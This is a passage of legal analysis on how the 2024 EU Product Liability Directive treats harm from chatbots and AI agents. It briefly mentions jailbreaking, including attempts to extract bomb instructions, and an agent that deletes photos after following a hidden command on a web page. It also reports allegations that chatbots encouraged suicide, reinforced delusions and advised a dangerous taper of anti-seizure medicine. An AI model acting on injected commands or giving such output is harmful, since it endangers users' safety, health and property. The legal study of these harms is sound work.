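Many users try to get round a chatbot's safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. They might claim that a forbidden question is research for a novel. The word "lawful" in recital 46 helps to distinguish between these cases. A distressed sixteen-year-old who asks about self-harm "for a story" breaks no law, and any maker can predict that this will happen. Someone working for days to extract bomb-making instructions is also predictable, but is preparing a crime. If the bomb injures a bystander, the maker might object to the bystander's claim on the same ground, even though the bystander did nothing unlawful. Neither recital deals with that situation.

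Courts must also consider the specific needs of the group of users for whom the product is intended. According to the European Law Institute, a product for children, elderly people or another vulnerable group should be safer than one for the average person. This clearly applies to a companion chatbot marketed to lonely people. A general chatbot isn't intended for a particular vulnerable group, but its maker can foresee that some users will be children or in distress. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) describes a chatbot that gave weight-loss advice to a user with an eating disorder. The same advice might have been harmless to most people, so a court that considered only the average user could miss the danger.

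Article 7(2)(c) concerns products that keep learning or acquire new features after they reach the market. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so most chatbots do not learn in the strict sense. But many store notes about a user for use in later conversations, and makers regularly connect their chatbots to new tools. Suppose a companion chatbot remembers months of conversation and gradually starts to endorse a man's belief that his neighbours are poisoning him. Its maker could not escape liability by showing that the chatbot behaved well on the first day. Krook argues that such harm can build up over weeks, months or years. Each message may look harmless, in which case the court has to judge the conversation as a whole.

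The effect of other products also matters if the maker could foresee it. An agent that reads e-mails and web pages will eventually read text that an attacker wrote to mislead it. The European Law Institute reads Article 7(2)(d) as allowing courts to ask whether a product can withstand corrupt data and interference from other software. An agent that deletes family photos because of a hidden command on a web page may therefore be defective, even though an attacker wrote the command.

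A product's failure to do something useful is not normally a safety defect, but Article 7(2)(i) makes an exception for products whose very purpose is to prevent damage, such as the smoke alarm mentioned in Recital 33. An app that checks moles for skin cancer has a similar purpose, and it fails to fulfil that purpose if it gives a patient with melanoma a false all-clear. It is less clear whether the exception covers a general chatbot with a feature for detecting suicidal users, because prevention is the purpose of the feature and not of the whole product.

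*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" only from high-risk systems. A general chatbot that answers a health question therefore usually has no statutory accuracy standard to meet, and a court must work one out from what the public is entitled to expect. A recall or similar step by an authority or the company is also relevant, but under recital 34 it does not create a presumption of defect. If a company withdraws an update because it made a chatbot agree too readily with users, a claimant can cite the withdrawal but must still show that the update was unsafe.

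### Warnings and later models

Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Recital 31 states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

The rule makes sense for chatbots because a notice that some answers are wrong does not help people avoid the danger. A label telling buyers to keep a heater away from curtains gives them a specific precaution to take, but the chatbot notice does not identify the wrong answers, so a parent who took it seriously would have to look up every dose elsewhere. Such notices may not make people more cautious either. Krook reports growing evidence that labels disclosing the use of AI can deepen users' trust, though this supports the point only indirectly because those labels describe what the system is, not how accurate it is.

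Warnings remain part of a product's presentation, though the European Law Institute notes that the directive does not fully settle their role. A specific warning at the right moment can make a product safer. If a hiker uploads a photograph of a mushroom and the chatbot replies that nobody can safely identify it from that angle, the hiker has a reason not to eat it. A general notice at the bottom of the screen has no comparable effect when the answer above it says the mushroom is edible.

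A claimant cannot prove a defect merely by showing that a newer model answers the same question correctly. Article 7(3) keeps the rule that a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one comes out later, and extends it to better products already on the market and to updates. Without this rule, every improvement would become evidence against the previous version, and companies might hesitate to release improvements. Because of the word "sole", a claimant may still use the newer model to help show that a safer design was possible, but needs other evidence that people were entitled to expect it.

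Wagner reads Article 7(3) as confirming that courts should judge a product by what was foreseeable and achievable at the relevant time, without hindsight. If the maker still controls the product after launch, Article 7(2)(e) sets that time at the moment control ends. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own computers normally remains under the maker's control. If the company discovers in March that the chatbot misstates doses and leaves it unchanged until a child is poisoned in June, it can hardly argue that the court should consider only what was known at launch the year before.

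### When a usually reliable model is wrong

Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot answers 10,000 questions about children's medicines correctly and then tells one parent to give ten times the right dose of cough syrup. The hardest issue under Article 7 is probably whether that one answer makes the chatbot defective.

Wagner's distinction between manufacturing and design defects helps explain the difficulty. A court can identify a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle, by comparing the product with a sound one. To identify a design defect, the court must first decide how safe the design should have been.

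Like the cracked bottle, the tenfold dose is a rare result that the maker never wanted. But the model that gave the wrong answer also gave the 10,000 correct ones, so the parent did not receive a faulty copy of the chatbot. The model might make the same mistake with another parent, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can react to small differences in phrasing. If courts treat the answer like a cracked bottle, makers will be liable for every dangerous mistake, but if courts treat it as a matter of design, they will have to decide how many mistakes a safe chatbot may make.

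The European Law Institute says Article 7 lets a court judge software by its behaviour, without inspecting the code or comparing it with a correct version. But it warns that errors are a constant and largely unavoidable feature of software, and that harm alone does not prove a defect because the public is not entitled to absolute safety. It leaves national courts to decide whether people can expect a skin cancer app to be free from the risk of error. Automatic liability for every wrong answer is therefore unlikely. A separate presumption for obvious malfunctions may help some claimants, but courts will need a standard for judging other cases.

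### A careful human

Because people often consult a chatbot instead of a pharmacist or doctor, a court might ask whether a careful professional would have made the same mistake. That question has no simple answer even if a system does better than professionals on average, for example if a diagnostic system gets 80 out of 100 emergency cases right and a group of physicians gets 50 right.

These results would not settle whether a particular wrong diagnosis was a defect. The system misses 20 diagnoses and the physicians miss 50, but the totals do not show how many cases both missed. The system's 20 might all be cases that physicians also find difficult, or they might include five that almost any physician would get right. A patient in one of those five cases has a much stronger complaint.

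A chatbot may also be less consistent than a careful professional. *Beyond Accuracy* lists sensitivity to the wording of a prompt among the systematic weaknesses of large language models. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 of 100 easy questions about medicines correctly on the first try, but only 85 correctly every time when testers repeat or slightly reword them. It then answers ten questions correctly at first but gets them wrong on another try. If a company demonstrates in court that its chatbot now gives the correct dose, that is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot does so reliably.

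A court could compare the system with professionals on overall performance or on the answer that caused the injury. Comparing overall performance would let a maker offset basic mistakes with excellent diagnoses elsewhere. If the court compared individual answers, it would treat a system as defective for missing one easy case, even if the system catches thirty diseases that physicians overlook and withdrawing it would lead to more deaths. The human comparison is therefore better for identifying suspicious mistakes than for deciding whether the whole product is defective.

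### Rival models

Claimants might instead compare the chatbot with its competitors. Under Article 7(3), they can't prove a defect just by showing that a better product exists, but competitors' products can show what is technically and commercially feasible. If nearly every other chatbot asks for a child's weight before it suggests a dose, the public can reasonably expect the pharmacy chain's chatbot to ask too.

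Comparing a chatbot with its competitors does not show whether it is safe if the whole industry has the same weakness. If chatbots in general were poor at interpreting photographs, for example, one that misidentified a hiker's mushroom would make mistakes similar to its competitors', but that would not show that any of them was safe enough to advise people on what to eat. A court that accepted the industry's usual performance as the standard would also give companies little reason to improve.

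### The overall error rate

An error rate depends on which questions it covers. A chatbot may be right 99.9% of the time overall, 99% about medicines and 90% about children's doses, and a defendant will prefer the first figure. For a claim over a child's dose of cough syrup, the last figure is the most relevant because it comes closest to the risk the parent ran.

Even a very low failure rate can produce many injuries. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates this by estimating the losses an AI company might face from copyright claims when users jailbreak its model. It takes a failure rate of 0.6% on a safety test, rounds it to 1%, and multiplies it by the share of queries that seek copyrighted material through a jailbreak, the share of failures that lead to liability, the number of queries a year and the average loss. The result is about $10,000 a year, a small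 sum for a large company. The 2024 Directive does not cover copyright losses, but the same method works for injuries.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 questions a day about medicine doses and gets one in 10,000 dangerously wrong. That makes ten dangerous answers a day, or 3,650 a year. If one in twenty injures somebody, the chatbot causes about 180 injuries a year despite being 99.99% accurate. If the error rate came from tests, the true number of injuries could be higher. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* argues that failure rates on tests are best treated as a lower bound on the risk in actual use. Tests leave out many situations, and real users behave differently from what tests assume.

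Average error rates are still useful evidence. If one chatbot gets doses wrong fifty times as often as its competitors on the same questions, its design is suspect. If careful testing finds hardly any errors of that type, the claimant's case is weaker. But a good average cannot prove that the maker could not have prevented a particular mistake. A car with an excellent accident record is still defective if its seat-belt buckle opens in a minor collision. Results on short exam questions also cannot prove that a chatbot is safe in a three-month conversation with a depressed teenager.

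### An available safer design

American courts often ask whether the maker could have used a safer design. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes this as the dominant US test, under which the existence of a feasible, less risky design, such as one with a better-trained content filter, is evidence of a defect. The test weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent.

Suppose each of the 180 injuries in the example causes an average of €20,000 in harm. A program that checks every dose against a medical database would prevent 90% of them, saving about €3.3 million a year, and would cost €1 million to run. On these figures, a chatbot without the check is defective. But precautions can make a product less useful. If the check blocked so many correct answers that users lost benefits worth €3 million, its total cost would be €4 million, and the chatbot without it would pass the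 test. Much of the argument in real cases is likely to be about this loss of usefulness, because a chatbot that refuses every medical question is very safe but of little use to a parent who needs an answer at night.

It is disputed whether courts may use this calculation under Article 7. Wagner thinks they can hardly avoid it in design cases. Germany's Supreme Court has taken this approach, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, has refused to weigh risks against benefits when deciding whether medicines are defective. The European Law Institute expects the dispute to continue until the Court of Justice resolves it. It also suggests that a claimant may not need to identify a safer design, since it may be enough to show a risk that people can reasonably expect not to exist.

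Until then, the same wrong answer could lead to different results in Munich and Paris. Of the four yardsticks, the safer design is the most useful for chatbots, because a court applying it examines the particular mistake and what the company could have done about it. Error rates and rival models are then evidence of how large the risk was and whether the precaution was practical. The approach works least well when nobody yet knows how to prevent a type of error. The court then has to decide whether the public should accept the risk or the company should have prevented its chatbot from addressing the subject.

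### One copy and the whole series

Under recital 30, a court can find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as a product already proven defective. The Court of Justice had accepted this in *Boston Scientific*, a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The reasoning suits software well because copies of a model are identical, so a design flaw in one is present in all.

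However, the first claimant has to prove a flaw in the model, such as a tendency to ignore a child's weight when recommending a dose, and not just a single bad answer. If the court regards the wrong dose as one of the occasional errors that the public must accept, other claimants have no defect to rely on.

Later claimants must also show that they used the same product. Companies often change a model without changing its name, and the same model can behave differently in two chatbots because each company adds its own instructions and filters. A flaw that injured a customer of the pharmacy chain may never appear in a travel agent's chatbot. The recital introduces the rule with the example of life-sustaining medical devices, which carry particularly high safety expectations. A court might therefore apply the rule to a program that calculates insulin doses but hesitate to extend it to a general-purpose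 chatbot.

### The harms that Article 6 covers

The directive provides compensation only when a natural person suffers a type of damage listed in Article 6, so companies cannot claim for their own losses. It no longer has the 500 ECU threshold for property damage or the option for member states to cap a producer's total liability, so small losses and very large ones both qualify.

The first category of harm is death and personal injury, which under Article 6 now expressly includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Recital 21 describes this as medically certified harm that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. Diagnosed depression or psychosis can qualify, but sadness or anxiety without a diagnosis does not. The European Law Institute considers this more a clarification than an extension, and notes that it may be narrower than some national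 laws on psychological harm.

Damage to property is covered unless the owner uses the property exclusively for professional purposes. A laptop used for both work and watching films is therefore covered, and according to the European Law Institute, the defendant must prove exclusively professional use. Damage to the defective product itself is not covered, nor is damage to a product caused by a defective component that the product's manufacturer built in or authorised. For example, if a boiler manufacturer connects a voice assistant to its boiler and the assistant switches the boiler off during a frost, the owner can claim for the flooded floor but not for the ruined boiler.

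The rule for data is stricter. Article 6 covers the destruction or corruption of data only if the victim does not use the data for professional purposes, and recital 22 excludes data with mixed uses to avoid too many lawsuits. If an agent wipes the laptop in the last example, the owner may therefore have a claim for the holiday photos but not for a contacts list that includes clients. Copying or leaking data does not count as destroying it.

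Wagner expects the protection of data to have little practical effect, because a person with a backup loses nothing and a person without one usually loses only something of sentimental value, which Wagner places outside the directive. That exclusion seems too broad. Article 6(2) covers non-material losses as far as national law allows compensation for them, so compensation for sentimental value may differ between member states. Recital 20 also includes the cost of recovering the data, which can be considerable.

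Data can also have a market value. In a chapter in Ebers and colleagues, Danda asks what happens if defective software deletes or alters digital assets, and notes that Article 6 does not limit the kinds of data it protects. Losses that lawyers would previously have considered purely financial might then become recoverable. For example, if an agent erased the only copy of the key to a private investor's cryptocurrency, the investor could argue that the lost money resulted from the destruction of private data. If the agent had instead sent the cryptocurrency to a fraudster, it would have destroyed no data, and the investor would have only a financial loss.

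Under recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves lead to liability. Pure economic loss is lost money that does not follow from an injury or from damage to property or data. A violinist whose hand is burned after following a chatbot's advice can therefore claim lost earnings, but not if she loses the same earnings because the chatbot gave her the wrong date for an audition.

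The table applies Article 6 to typical harms from chatbots and agents. "Covered" means only that the type of harm qualifies.

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A child is poisoned after a wrong answer about a dose | Covered | Personal injury |
| A user develops diagnosed psychosis after months of conversation | Covered | Medically recognised psychological harm |
| A user is upset by a cruel reply but has no medical condition | Not covered | Below the threshold for psychological harm |
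| An agent turns off the heating and a pipe floods the house | Covered | Damage to property |
| An agent deletes a family's only copy of its photos | Covered | Destruction of private data; national law decides on sentimental loss |
| An agent deletes an architect's drawings for a client | Not covered | Professional data |
| A chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal | Not covered by itself | Damage to reputation is not on the list |
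| A recruitment system rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Not covered | Discrimination |
| A chatbot reveals a user's medical history | Not covered | Privacy infringement |
| A chatbot's tax or investment advice costs a user €10,000 | Not covered | Pure economic loss |

Victims in the uncovered cases may have claims under other laws, such as those on data protection, discrimination or negligence, which Article 6(3) leaves intact. An uncovered harm can also lead to a covered one. If a chatbot's false accusation causes the victim to develop clinical depression, Article 6 covers the depression as a type of damage, but not the injury to reputation. The victim would still have to show that the safety people can expect from a chatbot includes protection from false accusations. Courts have so far dealt with such accusations mainly under other laws.

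Article 6 therefore leaves out much of the harm people associate with AI. The European Law Institute notes that discrimination, manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people will often cause no compensable damage. But when manipulation leads to illness or death, Article 6 does cover that type of harm.

### Lawsuits over suicide and psychological harm

Most lawsuits that link chatbots to suicide or mental illness are American. In an early reported case in Europe, a Belgian man killed himself after a chatbot built on the open-source model GPT-J encouraged him to. Krook cites the case, from a March 2023 newspaper report, as an example of a chatbot manipulating a vulnerable user.

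In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, the parents of a boy who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT coached him. The European Law Institute included the case in a June 2026 survey of American litigation. The only verdict among the survey's examples came in *K.G.M. v Meta*, where a Los Angeles jury found the social media companies Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn users. According to the survey, many of the American cases have settled before the courts could give a final answer.

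More families sued in 2026. On 11 June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in an American court, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports her allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco. One concerns the death of fifteen-year-old Mathias Habib, and the announcement also describes harm to users' mental health. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), published on 1 December, describes what appears to be the Habib case as one of 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI.

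*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI that the attorneys general of eight US states, including Arizona and West Virginia, also announced on 14 October 2026. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI has replied that it has built strong protections for younger users. The suits are at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven.

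Another type of claim concerns medical advice. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Under EU law, this claim is closer to the tenfold dose of cough syrup than to the suicide cases, because a court could compare the schedule with what a careful doctor would have recommended. Courts have no similarly exact standard for judging a long conversation with someone in despair.

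The American suits do not bind European courts, but they show how claimants may frame such cases. According to the European Law Institute, claimants rely on both strict and negligence-based product liability and allege unsafe design or missing warnings. A European claimant could likewise focus on the chatbot's design, such as a memory that reinforces a user's despair or a failure to interrupt a dangerous conversation. The institute has no doubt that a companion chatbot which urges a lonely user towards suicide is a product, but it leaves national courts to decide whether the public is entitled to expect that a chatbot will not do this. Courts would very likely decide that the public is, because makers can foresee such conversations and no user benefits from the encouragement.

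Causation will often be harder to prove. The user's own act comes between the chatbot's words and the death, and there may be other causes, such as bullying or an existing illness. The 2024 Directive makes causation easier to prove in some cases, but it does not define the causal link or explain how to treat several causes. National laws differ considerably on both points, so two families with the same evidence might receive different judgments. National law also decides whether parents can claim for their own losses, because recital 27 gives rights to indirect victims only where a member state's law already does so.

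## How disclosure and the presumptions of proof work

After an accident with a chatbot, the company that runs it usually holds most of the evidence. It can find out which version of the model answered, how that version performed in tests and whether other users have complained, while the injured person may have only a screenshot. Article 10(1) of the 2024 Directive still requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, as the 1985 Directive did. National law sets the standard of proof, which is often a high degree of probability, according to recital 48.

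The reformed directive adds two rules that help claimants. Under Article 9, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and under Article 10, it must presume a defect, a causal link or both in certain situations. A presumption is a fact the court must accept once the claimant has shown another fact, unless the defendant rebuts it. *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (Rimkutė, 2025) argues that these rules make product liability even stricter.

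### Obtaining evidence from a company

Article 9 applies once the claimant has gone to court and presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. This requires less evidence than proving the claim. The parent in the cough syrup example could probably show plausibility with a screenshot of the wrong dose and a hospital record of the overdose. A parent who remembers that a chatbot gave a wrong figure, but not which chatbot or when, probably could not.

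The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. In the example, the pharmacy chain may have the conversation and its own instructions to the model, but the laboratory has the test results. Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a parent who sues only the chain cannot use Article 9 to obtain the laboratory's files and may have to sue both companies to see them.

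Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and under recital 42, courts should avoid non-specific searches for irrelevant information. A court would probably refuse a request for every document about medical safety, but would find it harder to refuse a request for the test results on children's doses for the model version the parent used. Claimants may struggle to be that specific about documents they have never seen, and the directive leaves the required level of detail to national law.

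Rimkutė gives logs, training data and internal performance records as examples of evidence that might reveal a defect in an AI system. A claimant could ask a model developer for the following:

| Evidence | What it could show | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the conversation | The exact question and answer, and any warning | The company no longer has it |
| Results of safety tests | How often the model made this type of mistake | The tests are a trade secret |
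| Incident reports and complaints | Whether other users suffered the same harm | They contain other people's private data |
| Version history | Which model answered, and what the company changed later | A later improvement does not prove an earlier defect |
| Training data | Whether the advice came from an unreliable source | The request is far too broad |

Test results and incident reports will often be the most useful evidence, because one conversation rarely shows whether a mistake was isolated. In *Boston Scientific*, for example, the pacemakers and defibrillators belonged to a group with a significantly higher failure rate than normal, as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains. Training data will probably be less useful, because there is so much of it and experts can seldom trace one answer to particular documents.

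Wagner expects the lack of evidence to be worse with complex software than with physical products, because an expert has no object to examine. An engineer can test a burnt kettle months after the fire, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day, and its maker may have replaced the model by the time the case reaches court.

Under recital 42, a company may have to create a document that does not yet exist by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. A court could, for example, order an AI developer to search its complaints and list those about doses of medicine. But the recital refers to "available evidence", so it probably does not oblige the developer to run new experiments on its model. A claimant who wants to know how the model would answer 10,000 similar questions may need an expert appointed under national law.

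The court can also require the company to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. *Proposal for a new EU Product Liability Directive*, published by the defence lawyers' association IADC, warns that manufacturers may find it hard to simplify technical information without distorting it. A company can reduce that risk by supplying the original records with the explanation. It would have to explain those records to the judge anyway if it relied on them in its defence.

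Trade secrets do not automatically prevent disclosure. Recital 45 lets courts restrict who may read a document or attend a hearing, or give the other side a redacted version. A judge might allow only the claimant's lawyer and an independent expert to read a chatbot's hidden instructions. Courts must also protect confidential communications with lawyers, although national laws define these differently.

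Article 9(2) also lets a defendant ask the court to order the claimant to disclose evidence, if the defendant shows it needs that evidence to counter the claim. Wagner gives the example of information about earlier illnesses, and notes that the EU's older disclosure rules for intellectual property and competition cases contain no equivalent right. In a chatbot case, the company might ask for the claimant's medical records and the rest of the conversation. Someone who sues over months of intimate messages to a companion chatbot may have to show many of them to the company's lawyers, which could deter some victims from suing.

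### When a company does not disclose

If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires, the court must presume that the product is defective. According to Rimkutė, this moves the burden of proof to the defendant, so if the judge is still in doubt at the end of the case, the defendant loses on that point. The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that its chatbot was safe, but it will struggle to do so if it has withheld its test results. The claimant must still prove the causal link. For example, if the defendant withheld its tests on medicine doses, the claimant must still prove that the chatbot's answer caused a child's poisoning.

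Michot and Kristensen (2026) point out in *The New EU Product Liability Reform* that the directive does not define a failure to disclose. A company might produce its test results six months late, hand over 400 of 500 requested incident reports, or black out most of each page. National courts will have to decide whether any of these counts as a failure to disclose.

Deleted logs are a more serious gap. The duty covers only evidence the defendant has at its disposal, so a company that routinely erased a conversation after 30 days, before anyone complained, has probably not breached it. A company could reduce the evidence against it by keeping conversations only briefly. National law may penalise a company that destroys evidence after a claim begins, and under recital 46, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks logging functions that the law requires. But missing logs can also hurt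 an innocent company, which then cannot show that its chatbot gave the right answer.

### Breach of a safety rule

The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the type of harm that occurred. Suppose one law required medicine chatbots to refuse any dose above the official maximum, and another required them to report how much electricity they use. A chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose of cough syrup breaches the first law, so the parent can rely on the presumption. A breach of the second would not help the parent, because that law is not meant to prevent poisoning. There is disagreement about which duties in the AI Act count as safety requirements.

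Wagner found that Articles 7(1) and 10 treat the breach of a legal safety requirement inconsistently. Article 7(1) defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, so a breach should establish a defect outright. Article 10 treats the same breach only as grounds for a presumption, which the company can rebut. Wagner thinks the legislators overlooked the mismatch in the final editing, after Parliament had widened the definition in Article 7. If a company admits the breach but argues that its chatbot was safe anyway, that argument could succeed under Article 10 but not under Article 7. Under either article, a company can still argue that it met the requirement. Wagner would also read into Article 7 the condition that the requirement must aim to prevent the harm in question.

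### Whether a hallucination is an obvious malfunction

Under Article 10(2)(c), the court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, which is so clearly defective that making the victim prove it would serve no purpose. The presumption covers only the defect, because the claimant must already have shown that the malfunction caused the damage.

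Rimkutė compares this rule with an old principle in negligence law, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a cleaning robot suddenly accelerates and injures its user, the user does not have to find the error in its control software. Similarly, if an AI agent is asked to list a family's photos by date and deletes them instead, the result is so far from the request that the court needs no expert to recognise a malfunction.

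The rule is harder to apply to hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a language model presents as fact. It may cover the tenfold dose of cough syrup, since the parent asked an ordinary question and the answer contradicts the leaflet in the box. Under Recital 46, the test is whether anyone disputes the defect, so a court can reasonably judge the answer after the event and with a pharmacist's help. A company might object that the error was not obvious because the parent believed it, but an exploding bottle also looks normal until it explodes.

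The company might also make the weaker argument that nothing malfunctioned, because the model produced the wrong answer by the same process as its correct ones. But an exploding bottle has malfunctioned even though it obeys the ordinary laws of physics. The company's better argument relies on the European Law Institute's view that the public must accept some errors in software. If every false answer were an obvious malfunction, courts would presume a defect after each harmful mistake, and companies would have to prove that the error was one the public must accept.

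A false statement alone should therefore not be enough to trigger the presumption. It suits an answer that contradicts a settled and easily checked fact about safety, such as the maximum dose of a common medicine. It might also apply if a chatbot calls a death cap edible when given several clear photographs, but not if the only picture is so blurred that an expert could not identify the mushroom. It is poorly suited to advice on which doctors disagree, or to an answer that is correct in one context and dangerous in another.

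A company could rebut the presumption with reliable tests showing that such errors are extremely rare and that no reasonable precaution would have prevented this one. It could also prevent the presumption from arising by showing that the user altered the screenshot or obtained the answer through a use nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

### Harm typical of the defect

Under Article 10(3), once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Rimkutė's example is a drone with a known navigation fault that crashes into someone's property. The property owner does not have to prove that the fault, rather than a gust of wind, caused the crash. Wagner sees the rule as restating German case law that lets judges infer a cause from the normal course of events.

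The typical harm from a chatbot that overstates doses is an overdose of the medicine. The parent could rely on the presumption if the child had symptoms of such an overdose. The company could rebut the presumption by proving that the child drank from the bottle while the parent was in another room.

The rule is less helpful to a family whose son died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. Under Recital 47, courts should decide what is typical mainly from similar cases, and they have decided very few so far. As evidence builds up, the presumption may become easier for such families to use.

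Under Article 10(3), a court presumes causation if a defect has been established and the harm is typical of that defect. The directive does not state whether a presumed defect counts as established. Suppose a court presumes that a chatbot is defective because the laboratory that made it refuses to disclose its tests. The claimant should then be able to use Article 10(3) as well, because an unrebutted presumption replaces proof. However, it may be hard to decide what harm is typical of a defect that nobody has identified.

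### When proof is excessively difficult

The most disputed presumption, in Article 10(4), applies if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, despite the disclosure of evidence. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or link in question is likely, and the court must presume it.

Recital 48 lists factors that can make proof difficult, including the use of machine learning and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must give reasons for the difficulty but does not have to prove it. A parent suing over a chatbot would not have to explain the system's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. The company may contest both the difficulty and the likelihood.

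The use of AI should not be enough by itself to trigger this rule. If a model recommends a dose that is ten times too high, a pharmacist can explain why the dose is wrong in a few minutes, without knowing anything about language models. Proof is much harder if a companion chatbot gradually begins to support a user's delusions over several months. The company may disclose everything it has and still be unable to explain why the chatbot did so.

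Rimkutė describes the effect as a lower standard of proof. In an example with invented figures, a court hears the evidence and thinks there is a 60% chance that a chatbot was defective. Nobody disputes that its answer caused the injury. If national law requires the judge to be about 90% certain, the claimant loses under the ordinary rule. She may win under Article 10(4) if proof is excessively difficult and 60% counts as "likely".

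The directive sets no numerical threshold for "likely". Wagner would require a probability above 50% wherever a court can quantify it, and suggests that the German legislature make this clear. Wagner argues that the threshold should not be too low because a company can dispute the likelihood before any presumption arises, and the court's ruling on that dispute will usually decide the whole case.

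On Wagner's interpretation, the rule would help claimants more in some countries than in others. Irish courts already treat a fact as proved in ordinary civil cases if it is more likely than not, so a threshold of just over 50% would not lower the standard for Irish claimants. It is more plausible that Article 10(4) brings demanding national standards down to roughly the Irish level than that "likely" means less than 50%. Recital 48 presents the rule as relief from those demanding standards, and few people would call a 40% chance likely.

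The calculation changes if both the defect and causation are uncertain. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the chatbot was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the injury. The probability of both is only 36%, because in 100 such cases the chatbot would be defective in 60, and the defect would have caused the injury in 36 of those.

A court that considers the two elements in turn could still find for the claimant. It would presume the defect because 60% is likely, treat the defect as given, and then presume causation for the same reason. The company would pay even though its defect had probably not caused the injury. If the court instead required a combined probability above 50%, each element would need to be about 71% likely. The wording supports the first approach, because recital 48 describes a separate test for each element. But Article 10(4) requires courts to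 consider all the relevant circumstances, so a judge may be able to reject a case that is improbable as a whole.

### The dispute over Article 10(4)

Business groups objected to this presumption while the EU institutions were negotiating the law. The Institute for Legal Reform, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that it would shift the burden of proof to defendants in cases about complex products and could hamper innovation. The law firm Jones Day (2023) particularly criticized Parliament's proposal to replace "likely" with "possible". A claimant could then have succeeded unless a defect was impossible, which the firm considered effectively a reversal of the burden of proof.

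The legislators kept "likely", and recital 48 states that the rule should avoid reversing the burden of proof. In other respects the final text is more favourable to claimants than the Commission's draft. The draft required "sufficiently relevant evidence" and proof that the product had contributed to the damage, but Article 10(4) mentions neither.

Some lawyers would restore a stricter test through interpretation. McCann FitzGerald's *Irish Product Liability Update* (2023) argued that the claimant's evidence would presumably have to be serious, specific and consistent, or else courts might accept dubious theories. The phrase comes from a 2017 Court of Justice judgment on whether a hepatitis B vaccine had caused a man's multiple sclerosis. That standard would be a sensible guide to the quality of the evidence. In a chatbot case, it would exclude a claim based only on the user falling ill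 after a conversation, but not one based on a dozen similar conversations that ended the same way.

The IADC paper raises a different concern, that a company can face the presumption even after it has disclosed everything the court ordered. A court can sometimes see that a product is unsafe without knowing why, so a defect can still be likely when full disclosure has revealed no malfunction and no breach of a safety rule. For example, if a company's own logs show its chatbot encouraging delusions in user after user, a defect is likely even if no engineer can find the cause.

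The worry about predictability is better founded. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna who served on an EU expert group on liability and new technologies, called the provision a "loose cannon" because it is hard to predict how national courts will use it. Wendehorst expected it to matter most for AI, according to Bertuzzi (2024) in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*. The directive defines neither "excessive" nor "likely", and under recital 48 courts assess difficulty case by case, so two judges could agree on all the facts about a chatbot and still disagree on whether the presumption applies.

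Defenders of the rule can reply that the claimant must still show likelihood and that the defendant may rebut every presumption. The burden of proof is not reversed as long as courts enforce the likelihood requirement. A claimant whose case is only 20% likely to be right loses, whereas under a true reversal she would win unless the company proved its product safe. The right to rebut protects defendants less here than elsewhere, because by the time a court finds a defect likely, it has normally heard the company's evidence against one. A company that cannot explain its own model's behaviour may have little to add, although it can still use test results to show that the model was safe. Article 10(4) therefore lowers the standard of proof without abolishing it, but companies and victims will not know by how much until the Court of Justice has ruled.

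### A poisoning claim from start to finish

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a poisoning linked to a chatbot. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He began to hallucinate in hospital and stayed there for three weeks. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

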